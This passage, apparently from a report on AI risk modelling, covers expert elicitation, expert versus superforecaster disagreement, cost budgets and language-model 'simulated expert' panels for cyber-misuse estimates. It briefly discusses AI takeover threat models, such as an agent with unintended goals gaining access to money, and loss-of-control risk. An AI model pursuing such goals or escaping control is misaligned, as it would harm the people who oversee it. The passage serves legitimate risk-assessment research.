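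The experts' estimates differed much more for quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes in a year and the damage per attack, than for probabilities. The spread on quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while the spread on probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues note that this may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a count has no upper limit.

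Whatever its cause, disagreement about counts can change the model's estimate of expected damage more than disagreement about probabilities. The model multiplies its factors, so if two experts differ tenfold on the number of attackers and agree on everything else, their estimates of expected damage also differ tenfold. For a step with a baseline probability of 25%, their estimates can differ by a factor of four at most, between 25% and 100%, as long as neither thinks that AI would make the step harder. A modeller with limited expert time should probably spend more of it on the counts, although the benchmark tasks are much more closely related to the probabilities.

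The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they should if they know they are far from the consensus. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the ranges and this distance, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was between 0.08 and 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. The test only measures consistency with colleagues, so an expert who scored badly could still be closest to the truth.

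A few answers look like slips. One expert estimated a quantity at a third of its baseline value, which would mean that AI makes attackers much worse off. Another gave identical answers for all five tasks attached to one quantity. Software could flag such answers as experts enter them and prompt the experts to confirm them.

### Choosing questions that would change someone's mind

All of this assumes that the modeller knows what to ask, which is a large assumption for loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies forecasting methods, has tried letting experts choose the questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as AI driving the world's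 population below 5,000. They then asked for events that would change that probability a great deal and that had at least a 10% chance of happening. The 10% could be conditional on an earlier event in the list, so the answers formed a tree, a simple kind of Bayesian network.

The interviews yielded 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the extinction risk would change if it did or did not happen. The team used these estimates to rank the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer.

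In a simplified version of the measure, a question's value is the expected size of the change in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the extinction risk at 10%. One event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 60%. If it doesn't happen, the estimate must fall to about 9.5%, because the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the original 10%. The expected change is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about one percentage point. Another event has a 30% chance of happening and would raise the estimate only to 20%. If it doesn't happen, the estimate falls to about 5.7%, and the expected change is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.3, or about six points. The second event therefore makes the better question, even though it would raise the estimate less. Checking answers against the averaging rule also reveals incoherent ones, such as those of someone who would become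 more worried whether or not an event happened.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. The best interview question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths to which people respond badly, scored about 6% of the maximum possible value. The second-best popular question, on whether a machine would win a well-known bet about passing for human, scored only 0.27%. Popular questions are often about events that people find interesting in themselves, and a modeller who fills a network with them will end up with nodes that hardly affect the outcome.

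However, the raters were all superforecasters and fairly sceptical of AI risk, so the ranking reflects what would move sceptics. The institute found a similar split when it brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to find the source of their disagreement. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group's most important cruxes concerned alignment and alignment research. Theory seldom persuaded the sceptics, who would change their minds mainly after demonstrations of harmful AI or the development of lethal technologies. A network meant for both groups needs nodes for the cruxes of each.

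### Experts, superforecasters and their record on AI

Different kinds of forecasters disagree about the risk of catastrophe, as individuals do. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts interviewed for the conditional trees averaged 17%, much higher than the tournament's 3%, partly because a few high answers raise a mean more than a median and partly because the interviewers had chosen people who were already very concerned. An expert estimate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who selected the experts.

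The superforecasters' better records are a reason to side with them, but those records come from questions that resolve within a year or two, about kinds of events that had happened before. The experts know more about AI, but people who fear a technology are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. McCaslin and colleagues note that their study can't separate these explanations for the disagreement, since nearly everyone in it was either a worried expert or a sceptical superforecaster.

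Experts and superforecasters now almost agree on how powerful AI will become. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its standing panel from April and May of that year. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

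Panellists also forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of historic technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would reach the top two levels, which include agriculture and the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave 31.5%. Those levels are close to the definition of transformative AI. The survey's reported questions did not cover the chance of catastrophe, so we can't tell whether the 2022 gap on that question has narrowed. If it hasn't, the two groups now disagree less about whether very powerful AI will arrive than about what will happen when it does.

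Forecasts have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The experts' forecast was closer, which is some evidence for listening to specialists about capabilities.

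In the 2026 survey, panellists forecast the longest software task that AI systems would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time recorded by METR, an organisation that measures this, was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by December and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Most of the increase that both groups had forecast had therefore happened with more than seven months of the year left.

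This record matters more for some nodes in a risk model than for others. A node such as "AI systems can do a month of skilled programming by 2028" depends directly on the speed of progress, so a modeller has good reason to raise the panel's estimate or move the date forward. SaferAI's hardest-task question has experts assume the capability, so an expert can be wrong about when such a system will arrive and still be right about what a criminal could do with it. There is no comparable record for those answers, because nobody has yet measured how often real attackers succeed with a system of a given benchmark score.

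## How much expert time a risk model takes

The nine-person ransomware panel provided estimates for a model of one kind of attack on one kind of company. Murray and colleagues had built eight other cyber risk models, but they didn't repeat the procedure for those because it was too demanding and there were too few suitable experts.

Formal expert elicitation was slow long before it was used for AI. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. The largest example they cite is NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 risk assessment of five nuclear plants, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years. For AI misuse, Murray and colleagues estimate in their methodology paper that a single risk model takes up to a month of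 part-time work per expert.

### An answer budget

The running totals below count the answers the ransomware study required, calculated from its published design.

| Item | Number | Answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters to estimate | 10 | 10 |
| Capability levels for each parameter | 5 | 50 |
| Answers at each level (lowest, highest, best guess, confidence) | 4 | 200 |
| Rounds | 2 | 400 per expert |
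| Experts | 9 | 3,600 |
| Risk models | 9 | 32,400 |

The ten parameters match the study's list of six attack steps and four quantities. The steps are breaking in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, moving between machines, encrypting the data and extorting payment. The quantities are the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes, the ransom size and the recovery cost. The last row of the table is hypothetical, and the true figure would differ because the nine models don't all have ten parameters. The phishing model, for example, has no step for moving between machines.

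If a month of part-time work is 40 hours, an expert has 48 minutes for each combination of parameter and capability level, including the reading, written rationales, workshop and both rounds. At $300 an hour, the panel would cost $108,000, and nine such panels nearly $1 million. A large AI company could easily afford that, but a university group or small regulator probably couldn't.

The budget leaves out the work that comes before the panel meets. Murray and colleagues repeatedly consulted four cybersecurity experts to choose the nine scenarios, and another expert reviewed each model's baseline, meaning its estimates for a world without useful AI. Finding the baseline figures also took research. For example, two companies that track ransom payments put the share of victims who pay at about 30%, while a survey by the security company Sophos suggested more than 56%. The team used 30%, reasoning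 that Sophos may have asked victims about their worst incident.

### Limits that money does not remove

Panellists are hard to find. Only about one in five of the people the SaferAI team approached joined the ransomware study, and at that rate, recruiting a fresh panel for each of the nine models would take about 390 invitations. The same nine people could do all the models, but at a month per model they would be busy for most of a year. Splitting one model between two panels also has a drawback, because estimating one parameter helps an expert estimate the others. Murray and colleagues expect panellists to be even harder to find for biological weapons, since biology overlaps less with AI than cybersecurity does.

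The team spread the estimates over several weeks, partly because tired experts give poor answers. They also didn't have to find a date that suited everyone, but the study took longer.

Facilitators also need time between rounds to learn where the experts disagree and why. Nine experts who each write 50 rationales produce 450, which take 15 hours to read at two minutes each. A workshop that spent five minutes on each of the 50 combinations would last more than four hours, so facilitators focus on the largest disagreements. They could therefore miss an error that all nine experts share.

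The number of questions also grows faster than the model, because a conditional probability table doubles in length with each yes/no parent. Jackson and colleagues list both the number of parameters and the difficulty of getting good estimates from experts as limits on Bayesian networks. Murray and colleagues avoid long tables by asking only for the probability of each step given that the previous step succeeded. This is enough to calculate the chance that an attack succeeds, because an attack fails if any step fails. But the resulting network can't be used to estimate other probabilities, such as how likely it is that the attackers ever gained administrator rights if they failed to encrypt the data.

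Each parameter is tied to one benchmark. With two benchmarks of five levels each, an expert would have to estimate each parameter for 25 combinations of levels instead of five levels, giving 2,000 answers in total instead of 400.

Asking experts about correlations adds more questions. Judging each of the 45 pairs among ten parameters at all five capability levels would add 225, and these are harder than the original ones. For example, the number of criminal groups and their chance of success are probably correlated, since better odds should attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues give this example but leave the link out. A modeller can instead add a common cause, such as the attackers' skill, and ask how each step depends on it. This takes one set of questions per step instead of one per pair, but it assumes that the steps are related only through that cause.

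### How far MTAIR got with numbers

By the 2022 report, the MTAIR team had not finished its second stage, filling its much larger map with experts' numbers. The team planned to collect experts' beliefs about the map's structure as well as their probabilities, let users replace these with their own, and calculate the results by random sampling.

In 2021, when this stage was still largely a plan, the team explained that its main focus until then had been mapping the debate. Funding may also have mattered. When the laboratory's year of funding ended, the members from outside the laboratory continued with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. The burden on experts was also a concern, and had already been a reason against using a strict Bayesian network.

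A hypothetical map of 100 yes/no nodes, each with two yes/no parents, would need 400 probabilities. If experts gave the four IDEA answers for each probability in two rounds, every expert would supply 3,200 answers, eight times as many as in the ransomware study. That is for a single state of AI progress, without the five capability levels. No panel has done anything like this for loss of control, which helps explain why estimates of that risk still come mainly from individuals.

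### Asking fewer questions

The simplest way to save expert time is to use fewer nodes. In the ransomware design, each parameter removed saves 40 answers per expert, but this makes the questions harder. For example, attackers may move from machine to machine several times in one attack, and the later moves are easier because they can reuse a method that has already worked. Murray and colleagues treat these moves as one step, so the expert has to guess how many there will be and combine them in their head. The researchers acknowledge that this may lower the quality of the estimates.

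A noisy-OR gate keeps the nodes but shortens the tables. It suits an outcome that several causes can each produce on their own:

P(outcome) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × ∏ⱼ (1 − pⱼ)^xⱼ

Here xⱼ is 1 if cause j is present and 0 if it is absent, and pⱼ is the probability that cause j would produce the outcome by itself. The "leak", p₀, is the probability that something outside the model produces it. With ten yes/no causes, the expert gives 11 probabilities instead of 1,024.

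Asking experts one more question, to estimate the leak (the chance of success by a path outside the model), can change the result considerably. In an earlier example, deceptive emails worked 15% of the time and stolen passwords 8%, which gave a 22% chance of entering a network, compared with 30% based on records. Adding a leak of 10% raises the result to 1 − 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.92, or about 30%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, though they accept that their models don't contain every path to success.

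The drawback of a noisy-OR gate is that it assumes the causes don't reinforce each other. Suppose an AI agent causes serious harm 1% of the time if it has unintended goals but no access to money, and 1% of the time if it has access to money but harmless goals. With no leak, the gate gives about 2% for an agent with unintended goals and access to money. In many arguments about AI takeover, the danger comes entirely from the combination, and someone who accepts them might say 30%. Using a noisy-OR gate would exclude that view from the model even if nobody had argued against it.

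SaferAI's rule of skipping steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI spared the ransomware panel four steps:

| Skipped step | Success without AI |
|---|---|
| Mapping the victim's network | 85% |
| Collecting the data | 90% |
| Sending commands to the malware | 90% |
| Copying the data out | 85% |

Including the four skipped steps would have raised the number of answers needed from each expert from 400 to 560. But the chance that all four succeed is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 59%. If AI made all four certain, the chance of a technically successful attack would rise from 6.4% to 10.9%, and the model would leave out the whole increase. A modeller can limit this error by checking the combined probability of the skipped steps instead of each one separately. The rule saves no expert time for loss of control, because there is no AI-free baseline to compare with the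 85% threshold.

A modeller can also reuse parts of one model in another. The SaferAI team modelled ransomware attacks on large companies as well as small ones. If the six step probabilities could carry over, experts would have to re-estimate only the four quantities, which takes 160 answers instead of 400. But large companies defend themselves differently. A survey the team cites found that 87% of large companies use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, compared with 34% of medium-sized ones. Criminals who steal an administrator's password will therefore get further in the smaller company. Reuse is safer when the modeller first asks an expert which steps depend on the target.

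### Where an hour of expert time is worth most

If a panel can't study every parameter, the modeller has to choose which ones it will study. The Forecasting Research Institute ranked questions by how far the answers would move a forecast. A decision-maker can measure the value of information in money, as the expected gain from knowing the answer before deciding.

The ransomware model's baseline has 10 criminal groups each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, which comes to about $102 million a year. Suppose a government could halve this damage with a programme that costs $30 million a year. The programme is worth buying if the annual damage is above $60 million, so on the best estimate the government should buy it.

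The team's best estimate for running malicious code is 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%. For moving between machines it is 65%, with a range from 50% to 80%. For simplicity, we can suppose that each step's true value is the low end with probability 0.25, the best estimate with probability 0.50, and the high end with probability 0.25.

| Step | Damage at the low end | Damage at the high end | Could the answer change the decision? |
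|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | $41 million | $184 million | Yes |
| Moving between machines | $78 million | $126 million | No |

If malicious code runs only 20% of the time, the programme prevents about $20.5 million of damage and loses $9.5 million. There is a 25% chance of this, and knowing it in advance would save the $9.5 million, so the information is worth about $2.4 million. That is the most the government should pay to settle the question, and a panel would be worth less because it would only narrow the range. Better knowledge of how attackers move between machines would improve the damage estimate, but on its own it has no value for this decision, because the programme is worth buying at either end of the range for that factor.

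The method's weakness is that it needs ranges before the experts have done their work. The modelling team chose the ranges above, and one expert reviewed them. If the team was overconfident about a step, the range for that step will be too narrow, the calculation will show little value in studying it, and the panel won't get the chance to correct the mistake. A precaution that takes little time is to ask one or two outsiders for quick ranges on every parameter before deciding which ones deserve a full panel.

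### Why a finished panel goes out of date

Lorenz and Fritz describe a completed elicitation as a snapshot, because there is rarely money to reconvene the panel when the evidence changes or someone disputes an assumption. NUREG-1150 could take years because nuclear plant designs change slowly, but AI systems can change substantially while a panel is still at work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of the Cybench hacking puzzles. By October, Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's score as 55% in one part of their report and 60% in another. If the rise was steady, the best score increased by 17 to 20 percentage points over the length of a four-month Delphi study. Estimates of what criminals could do with the best system available at the start of such a study would have been out of date by the end.

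SaferAI's hardest-task question partly avoids this, but estimates about the criminals and their victims still go out of date. In Sophos's surveys, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. One well-known ransomware group now mostly steals its victims' files instead of encrypting them, so a model that requires encryption no longer describes the group's usual attack. Revising only the four quantities, in one round, would take 80 answers per expert. That is feasible if the same experts are still willing, but a change in how the attack works means redrawing the model and asking about the new steps.

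Estimates from a panel on loss of control would be harder to keep current. Without an agreed scale of difficulty for something like deception, the modeller can't use the hardest-task question. The experts would have to give estimates for particular systems or for a date, and replace them when new systems behaved differently.

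## Using language models in place of the expert panel

For the eight cyber risk models that SaferAI's human panel did not cover, Murray and colleagues took the estimates of AI's effect from a simulated panel, in which separate runs of a language model, each given an expert role, answer elicitation questions in place of people. This is far cheaper than a human panel. Lorenz and Fritz put the ransomware panel's questions to five simulated experts running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the two rounds together took about eleven minutes and cost $11.

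The savings are only worthwhile if the models' estimates are good. Researchers have tested this by asking models for figures the researchers already have, and by using models to repeat studies originally done with people.

### How a simulated panel works

Lorenz and Fritz call their procedure Scalable Delphi. It keeps the rounds of the Delphi method, but a language model plays every part, including the facilitator's. For the cyber questions it runs as follows:

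1. The analyst writes the question and an evidence block, which might contain baseline figures, a description of the attack and a benchmark task.
2. Five instances of the model each receive this text together with a role. The roles are a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
3. Each instance returns a best guess, a plausible range and a written rationale, without access to the other answers.
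4. Another instance, the mediator, summarises the answers without saying which role gave them. The summary covers the spread of the figures and the main arguments for going higher or lower, and it may not recommend a value.
5. Each expert instance receives the summary and either confirms its estimate or revises it, with a short reason.
6. A program pools the final answers, using the mean or, where the answers are skewed, the median.

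The whole procedure fits in one line:

estimate of expert j in round r = M(Q, E, πⱼ, Fᵣ₋₁)

M is the language model, Q the question, E the evidence, πⱼ the role and Fᵣ₋₁ the summary of the previous round, which is empty in the first round. The analyst can change any one of these and run the panel again. She could, for example, delete one incident report from E to find out how much the estimate depends on it, which she couldn't do with human experts who had already read the report.

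Murray and colleagues based SaferAI's version on the hardest-task question. The model first lists the skills the benchmark task requires and the simplest problems that a system at that level would still fail. A second prompt asks for the lowest and highest plausible success rates, a best guess, and a check on whether the increase over the baseline makes sense. It also includes the warning "historically you have been overconfident" and discourages round numbers.

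In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five roles and left out the discussion, because a second round had made little difference to the quality of the estimates. One cybersecurity expert then checked all the results for implausible ones.

### Filling in a missing score

The true values of the quantities in a risk model are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel on a similar task with known answers. Success rates for many AI agents are available from several benchmarks. They hid one result at a time, gave the panel the others along with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing one.

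Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles, had results for 20 agents. CyberGym, which asks agents to write attacks on known flaws in open-source software, had results for 23. BountyBench had results for ten agents on three kinds of task (finding, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities), giving 30 results to hide. These tests used one round and no mediator.

| Benchmark | Correlation with real scores, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Claude Opus 4.1 | Average error, GPT-5.1 | Average error, Claude Opus 4.1 | Error from guessing the mean of the others |
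|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 points | 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 points | 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 points | 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

The panels were much better than a simple average. Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the two in the table. A third, Llama-4 Maverick, was clearly worse on Cybench, with a correlation of 0.74.

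The BountyBench correlation is less impressive than it looks because patching a known flaw is much easier than finding an unknown one. Agents succeeded at patching between 25% and 90% of the time, and at finding between 0% and 12.5%. Guessing the average for each kind of task, without knowing anything about the agents, would give a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the panels' estimates had an average correlation of 0.71 with the real scores, so the panels were only moderately good at telling one agent from another.

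Lorenz and Fritz also tested whether the panels used the evidence. When they removed the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks, leaving only the numbers, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. On BountyBench, where the table of numbers has a visible pattern, it stayed at 0.30.

A panel that guesses the average of the other scores should produce a negative correlation. If the scores are 10, 20 and 60, hiding the 60 leaves an average of 15 and hiding the 10 leaves an average of 40, so the guess is low when the true score is high. Adding a description of the benchmark changed little. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names and descriptions, which let the model reason that one system is weaker than another.

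Some Cybench results were published before the models' training cutoffs, so the models could have memorised the scores. Lorenz and Fritz tested this by asking for each score without supplying any other results. The average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, about three to four times the error in the main test. When they repeated the main test using only agents whose results came out after the cutoffs, the errors rose only slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points. Memorisation therefore explains little of the models' accuracy.

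Filling in a missing benchmark score is much easier than estimating a risk that nobody can observe. On Cybench the panel has 19 other results on the same puzzles, and the missing score usually lies between two of them. A panel asked how often criminals would succeed with an AI system that doesn't exist yet has no comparable results to work from.

The missing score is also a fixed number, whereas the success rate of an attack depends on assumptions about the attacker and the target. Seeing the attack succeed once would not establish the rate, since one success is compatible with a true rate of 20% or 80%.

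On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had done better than every agent the panel was shown, so the panel had to estimate beyond the known range. Most of the important questions about advanced AI also require such estimates. Failing the benchmark test would have been a good reason to reject simulated panels, but passing it is weaker evidence in their favour.

### The same questions put to people and to models

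Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies with language models. The first was the workshop in which two groups of experts estimated how often criminals would succeed in creating malicious software. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 16.6 points between the two human groups. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 12.8 points and were mostly higher.

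Group A was the more worried of the two groups, so here agreement with the experts means agreement with half of them. SaferAI's simulated experts seem to have gone the other way. Murray and colleagues summarise four tests in a technical report by their colleague Otter Quarks and others, published in 2025:

- The estimates followed the difficulty of the Cybench tasks.
- They rose when the hypothetical AI system was more capable.
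- They moved in the right direction when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences.
- They were close to those of one of two human groups.

In their later study, Murray and colleagues describe these estimates as matching those of the more conservative experts. If the two human groups are the ones from the malware workshop, each simulated panel's estimates were closer to those of a different group, so the panels did not resolve the disagreement a modeller would most want them to resolve.

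In the ransomware study, both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels gave probabilities close to those of the nine human experts, but their counts were not close. The table shows the median answers for the most capable AI system in the study. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
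| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in total each year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The number of attempts, and with it the expected damage, is about 19 times higher with Claude Opus 4.1 than with GPT-5.1. The rationales don't explain why. Those from both models include the same limits on growth, such as police action and a saturated market, but the baseline is multiplied by very different amounts. Lorenz and Fritz had another language model sort all 1,862 rationales, human and simulated, by the kinds of reasoning in them. After they accounted for the panel and the question, the kinds of reasoning explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates.

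The third study was Bamber's on sea-level rise, which used Cooke's procedure. Lorenz and Fritz had usable answers from 14 of the 22 specialists. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave medians of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the specialists. Lorenz and Fritz consider this near-term match good. The gap in millimetres is smaller than for later dates, but the models' estimates are only about half as high as the specialists'. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the specialists', while Claude Opus 4.1's was close to theirs. The two models' medians for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6, about as much as the models differed from the specialists. Bamber's study was published before either model was trained, so its results may have been in their training data.

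Lorenz and Fritz then added measurements made after 2018 to the evidence and ran the sea-level panel again with GPT-5.1. Its medians fell by 11% to 28%, with the figure for 2300 under high warming falling from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The rerun shows how easily an analyst can update a finished assessment, but not whether the update was the right size. The new measurements covered only a few years, and for each ice sheet they differed from the earlier trend by 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres, which is within the margin of error. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that such a small difference justifies cutting the estimate for 2300 by a fifth.

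### SaferAI's lower totals

Murray and colleagues compared their own simulated experts with the same nine people on the ransomware model. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of counts and amounts of money were often lower, by up to 70%.

The model multiplies its factors, so these gaps compound. The human experts' estimate of how much AI increases total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. Murray and colleagues conclude that their simulated panel may systematically underestimate the total risk. No human panel has checked the other eight models.

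Compared with people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower counts in SaferAI's study, and Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher counts in Lorenz and Fritz's. The same company made both models, and the questions came from the same study, but the prompts differed. The direction of the bias depends on the model, the prompt or both, so a modeller can't apply one correction to all language models.

For some parameters, SaferAI's simulated experts also gave a lower estimate for a harder task. This is inconsistent, because in the hardest-task question, a system that can solve a hard task can also solve all the easier ones, so it can't be less useful to a criminal.

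Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to the task's relevance to the attack step instead of its difficulty, or that they may have ranked the tasks by difficulty incorrectly. The human experts could also see all five tasks together, which may have led them to give steadily rising answers. In Lorenz and Fritz's version of the malware study, each simulated expert could see its earlier answers, and the panels' averages rose with every step. A smooth rise in the estimates may therefore result from how the analyst presents the questions, so it is not strong evidence of good judgement.

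In two of SaferAI's nine models, those covering spying by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, current AI appeared to make attacks less damaging than no AI at all. One reason given in some rationales was that an unreliable tool would slow skilled attackers down, which is plausible. But part of the decrease came from how the simulated experts gave their ranges.

To see how, suppose the baseline number of criminal groups has a lowest value of 5, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 45. SaferAI calculated the mean of such a distribution with a standard formula:

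mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In this example the mean is (5 + 40 + 45) / 6, or 15. Suppose a simulated expert then raises the most likely value to 11 but gives a narrow range from 8 to 14. The mean falls to (8 + 44 + 14) / 6, or 11, so the model calculates fewer criminals even though the expert expected AI to attract more. Plotting each range next to its baseline would reveal this problem, which checking only the best guesses would miss.

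### One ambiguous question

The clearest failure in Lorenz and Fritz's experiments concerned the size of the ransom. According to the briefing sheet, 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the average ransom in successful attacks, which could mean the average among victims who pay ($550,000) or among all victims (0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000). The human experts all used the higher figure. This fits the rest of the risk model, which already has a step for extorting payment, so using $165,000 would apply the 30% twice.

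The table shows the simulated experts' first answers for the least capable AI system, in thousands of dollars, with the original wording and with a version specifying that the amount was conditional on payment.

| Role | GPT-5.1, original | GPT-5.1, reworded | Claude Opus 4.1, original | Claude Opus 4.1, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive security specialist | 560 | 550 | 575 | 565 |
| Malware analyst | 180 | 575 | 175 | 575 |
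| AI security researcher | 180 | 550 | 180 | 580 |
| Threat intelligence analyst | 171 | 575 | 170 | 575 |
| Compliance officer | 180 | 575 | 170 | 560 |

With each of the two models, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000. After the rewording, all ten were within 6% of the human median of $550,000.

The discussion round made Claude Opus 4.1's estimates worse. The mediator reported an average of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher than the rest. The one instance that had read the question as intended then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it had been "an outlier on the high side". The GPT-5.1 instance in the same position kept its figure and explained that the others had probably mixed the ransom with the chance of payment. Human panels can also talk a correct minority out of its view, which is one reason to keep the first-round estimates.

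The cause was also hard to find in Claude Opus 4.1's rationales, which contained only phrases like "modest increases". The multiplication by 30% appeared in the reasoning trace, the longer text that the model generates before its answer. An analyst who saved only the numbers and rationales would have known that something was wrong without knowing the cause.

Two signs of trouble were visible even without human estimates. The answers were well below the $550,000 baseline, although AI was supposed to help the criminals, and they fell into two separate clusters. Neither sign would have appeared if all five instances had misread a question in the same way and given plausible answers.

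### Five roles, one model

Giving the instances different roles is meant to reproduce the variety of opinion on a human panel, but the effect is small. In the first round of the ransomware study, two roles running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same role running on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

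When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the malware study with five identical superforecasters, the averages changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. Giving one model five roles is therefore more like asking one expert five times than asking five experts. A modeller with a fixed budget would probably learn more by running the panel on models from several companies than by adding roles.

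People tend to read a panel's spread as a measure of uncertainty, so if five simulated experts end up at 41%, 41%, 42%, 42% and 42%, the figure looks firm, even though another company's model might have given 47%. Murray and colleagues also found less variation among their simulated experts than among people. Their human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI system became more capable, as one would expect, but the simulated experts did not. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, rather than the final spread, as signs of uncertainty.

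The simulated experts' ranges have a similar weakness. In the benchmark test, the plausible ranges contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The best guesses were much better. When Lorenz and Fritz sorted them into bands and compared the average guess in each band with the average result, the typical gap for the two leading models was between 1.6 and 4.1 points. A modeller could reasonably use the best guesses and replace the ranges with wider ones, based on how often past ranges missed.

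### Estimates that data can correct

Relying on a language model's estimate is less risky when later measurements can correct it. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) uses language models to supply prior distributions for simple statistical models in medicine. Each statistical model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements, and AutoElicit prompts the language model for a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. It repeats the request in 100 different wordings and combines the answers, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. Standard software then updates the prior with patient data.

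In one test, the statistical model had to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia, using sensors in their homes. The data were private, so they could not have been in the language model's training data. With a prior from AutoElicit, the statistical model reached good accuracy after about 15 labelled examples, more than six months earlier in the study than it did without that prior.

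Capstick and colleagues also tried giving the examples to the language model and asking for predictions directly. They found that it did not reliably update its estimates as the rules of probability require. It seems better to use a language model for the starting estimate and leave the updating to ordinary software.

Test data can outweigh a language model's estimate. Suppose a language model estimates a 20% success rate for some attack step, and the modeller treats this as worth ten observations, two successes and eight failures. A test then records 9 successes in 15 attempts. The combined estimate is (2 + 9) / (10 + 15), or 44%. Without the test, it would have stayed at 20%. Most nodes in a model of loss of control have no such test, so a language model's prior would also be the final estimate.

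Jackson and colleagues point out that nodes in AI risk models are more ambiguous than the medical predictions that AutoElicit was built for. They also cite Selby and others, who found that language models can supply informative priors but favour situations that are common in their training data, and that different models give inconsistent answers. Selby and others found that assigning the models expert roles improved the results, but the choice of role made little difference in Lorenz and Fritz's experiments.

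Language models can also be tested on how well they forecast events whose outcomes are later known. Lorenz and Fritz cite studies from 2024 in which language models that could search for information, or groups of different models, came close to the accuracy of human crowds. Those models are now old, and current ones can probably do better. ForecastBench tracks this progress by comparing the forecasts of people and AI systems, but Jackson and colleagues note that it has not covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

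A good forecasting record shows that a model can weigh evidence and give sensible probabilities, but, as with superforecasters, it is weaker evidence of how well the model predicts events with no precedent. Murray and colleagues argue that language models only need to match human forecasters to be useful, because they can produce many more estimates in the same time. Their argument holds for errors that vary from question to question, which tend to cancel out. But an error that a model makes on every question, such as assuming that few new criminals will enter the market, remains however many estimates it produces.

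### The system under assessment as assessor

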